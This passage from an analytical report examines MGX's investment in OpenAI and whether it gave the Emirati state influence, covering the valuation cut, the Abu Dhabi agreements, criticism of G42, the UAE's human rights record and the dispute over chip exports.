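OpenAI's lower valuation is the clearest sign of investor influence. The company cut it by $150 billion after some investors objected, according to documents seen by the Financial Times and cited by Dina.

The Emirati group MGX would not necessarily have wanted the price cut. The lower price gave an investor putting in $5 billion about 12 percent more shares, worth about $0.6 billion, but it also took $0.75 billion to $3 billion off the value of an existing 0.5 to 2 percent stake (calculated here). Still, MGX was leading the round, so OpenAI could hardly have settled on a price that MGX rejected.

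OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE at the same time, one person told CNBC. It may have agreed to the talks to secure the investment, or it may simply have needed the capacity. OpenAI plans to buy huge amounts of computing whoever its shareholders are, so the timing alone doesn't show that the investment depended on the talks.

On 2 November, four days before the first investors paid, Altman signed a set of agreements in Abu Dhabi while the crown prince watched. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes four deals:

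- The Abu Dhabi government will use OpenAI's models to help officials check applications for permits and certificates. A pilot already covers food imports.
- Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments and assess risks.
- Inception42, a G42 company, will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.
- The last agreement concerns energy.

*OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) noted that funds from the region were discussing the funding round at the same time. Neither article reports that the deals depended on the investment or vice versa. OpenAI sells to many governments and would have wanted these customers anyway. But the deals make it more dependent on Abu Dhabi, which can now withhold business as well as investment.

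OpenAI's other major decisions show no sign of Emirati influence. The company postponed its listing, which left MGX with no easy way to sell its shares. In August it paused some training and evaluation of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. There is no public report that MGX or an Emirati official requested or opposed either decision. But private conversations between Altman and Sheikh Tahnoon would leave no public trace, so weaker forms of influence cannot be ruled out.

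### What the critics object to

MGX's critics worry less about its votes than about the state behind it. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is also responsible for the UAE's national security, so the fund could be seeking access to technology or goodwill in Washington as well as a good return. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these aims apart.

American politicians have focused on G42, a founding partner of MGX. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42. He cited its links to Chinese companies that work with China's military. G42 denied the accusation and said it had sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, with security commitments that the American and Emirati governments supported.

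Human rights groups object to the Emirati government itself. In July 2024, an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life in prison after a mass trial that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned as unfair. Emirati authorities replied that the defendants had run a terrorist organisation. MGX's shares don't give the government access to ChatGPT users' conversations or let it decide how to use OpenAI's models. The November contracts are more relevant because they make the government a customer. The Abu Dhabi government says that officials in the permit project make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to a written rule.

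The loudest argument has been over advanced chips. After President Trump agreed in May 2025 to let the UAE buy large numbers of them, the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, warned that China might get hold of the chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that they come in eight-foot, two-ton racks that inspectors could easily count. His reply addresses the fear of smuggling, but not the possibility that a Chinese company could use the chips remotely over the internet.

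OpenAI and MGX have rarely answered such criticism in detail. MGX presents its investment as a commercial partnership and told CNBC it was "pleased to be a core partner to OpenAI", according to Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Joins US$6.6 Billion Share Sale Of OpenAI*. Stanciuc reported that when Bloomberg asked about the autumn talks, OpenAI declined to comment and MGX did not respond.

Altman defended the chip agreement, praising Sacks on X and calling its critics naive. His support helped a government whose fund owned OpenAI shares. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule against considering investors' interests for not explicitly covering lobbying. But OpenAI had its own strong reason to support the agreement, because it planned to operate Stargate UAE, which needed the chips.
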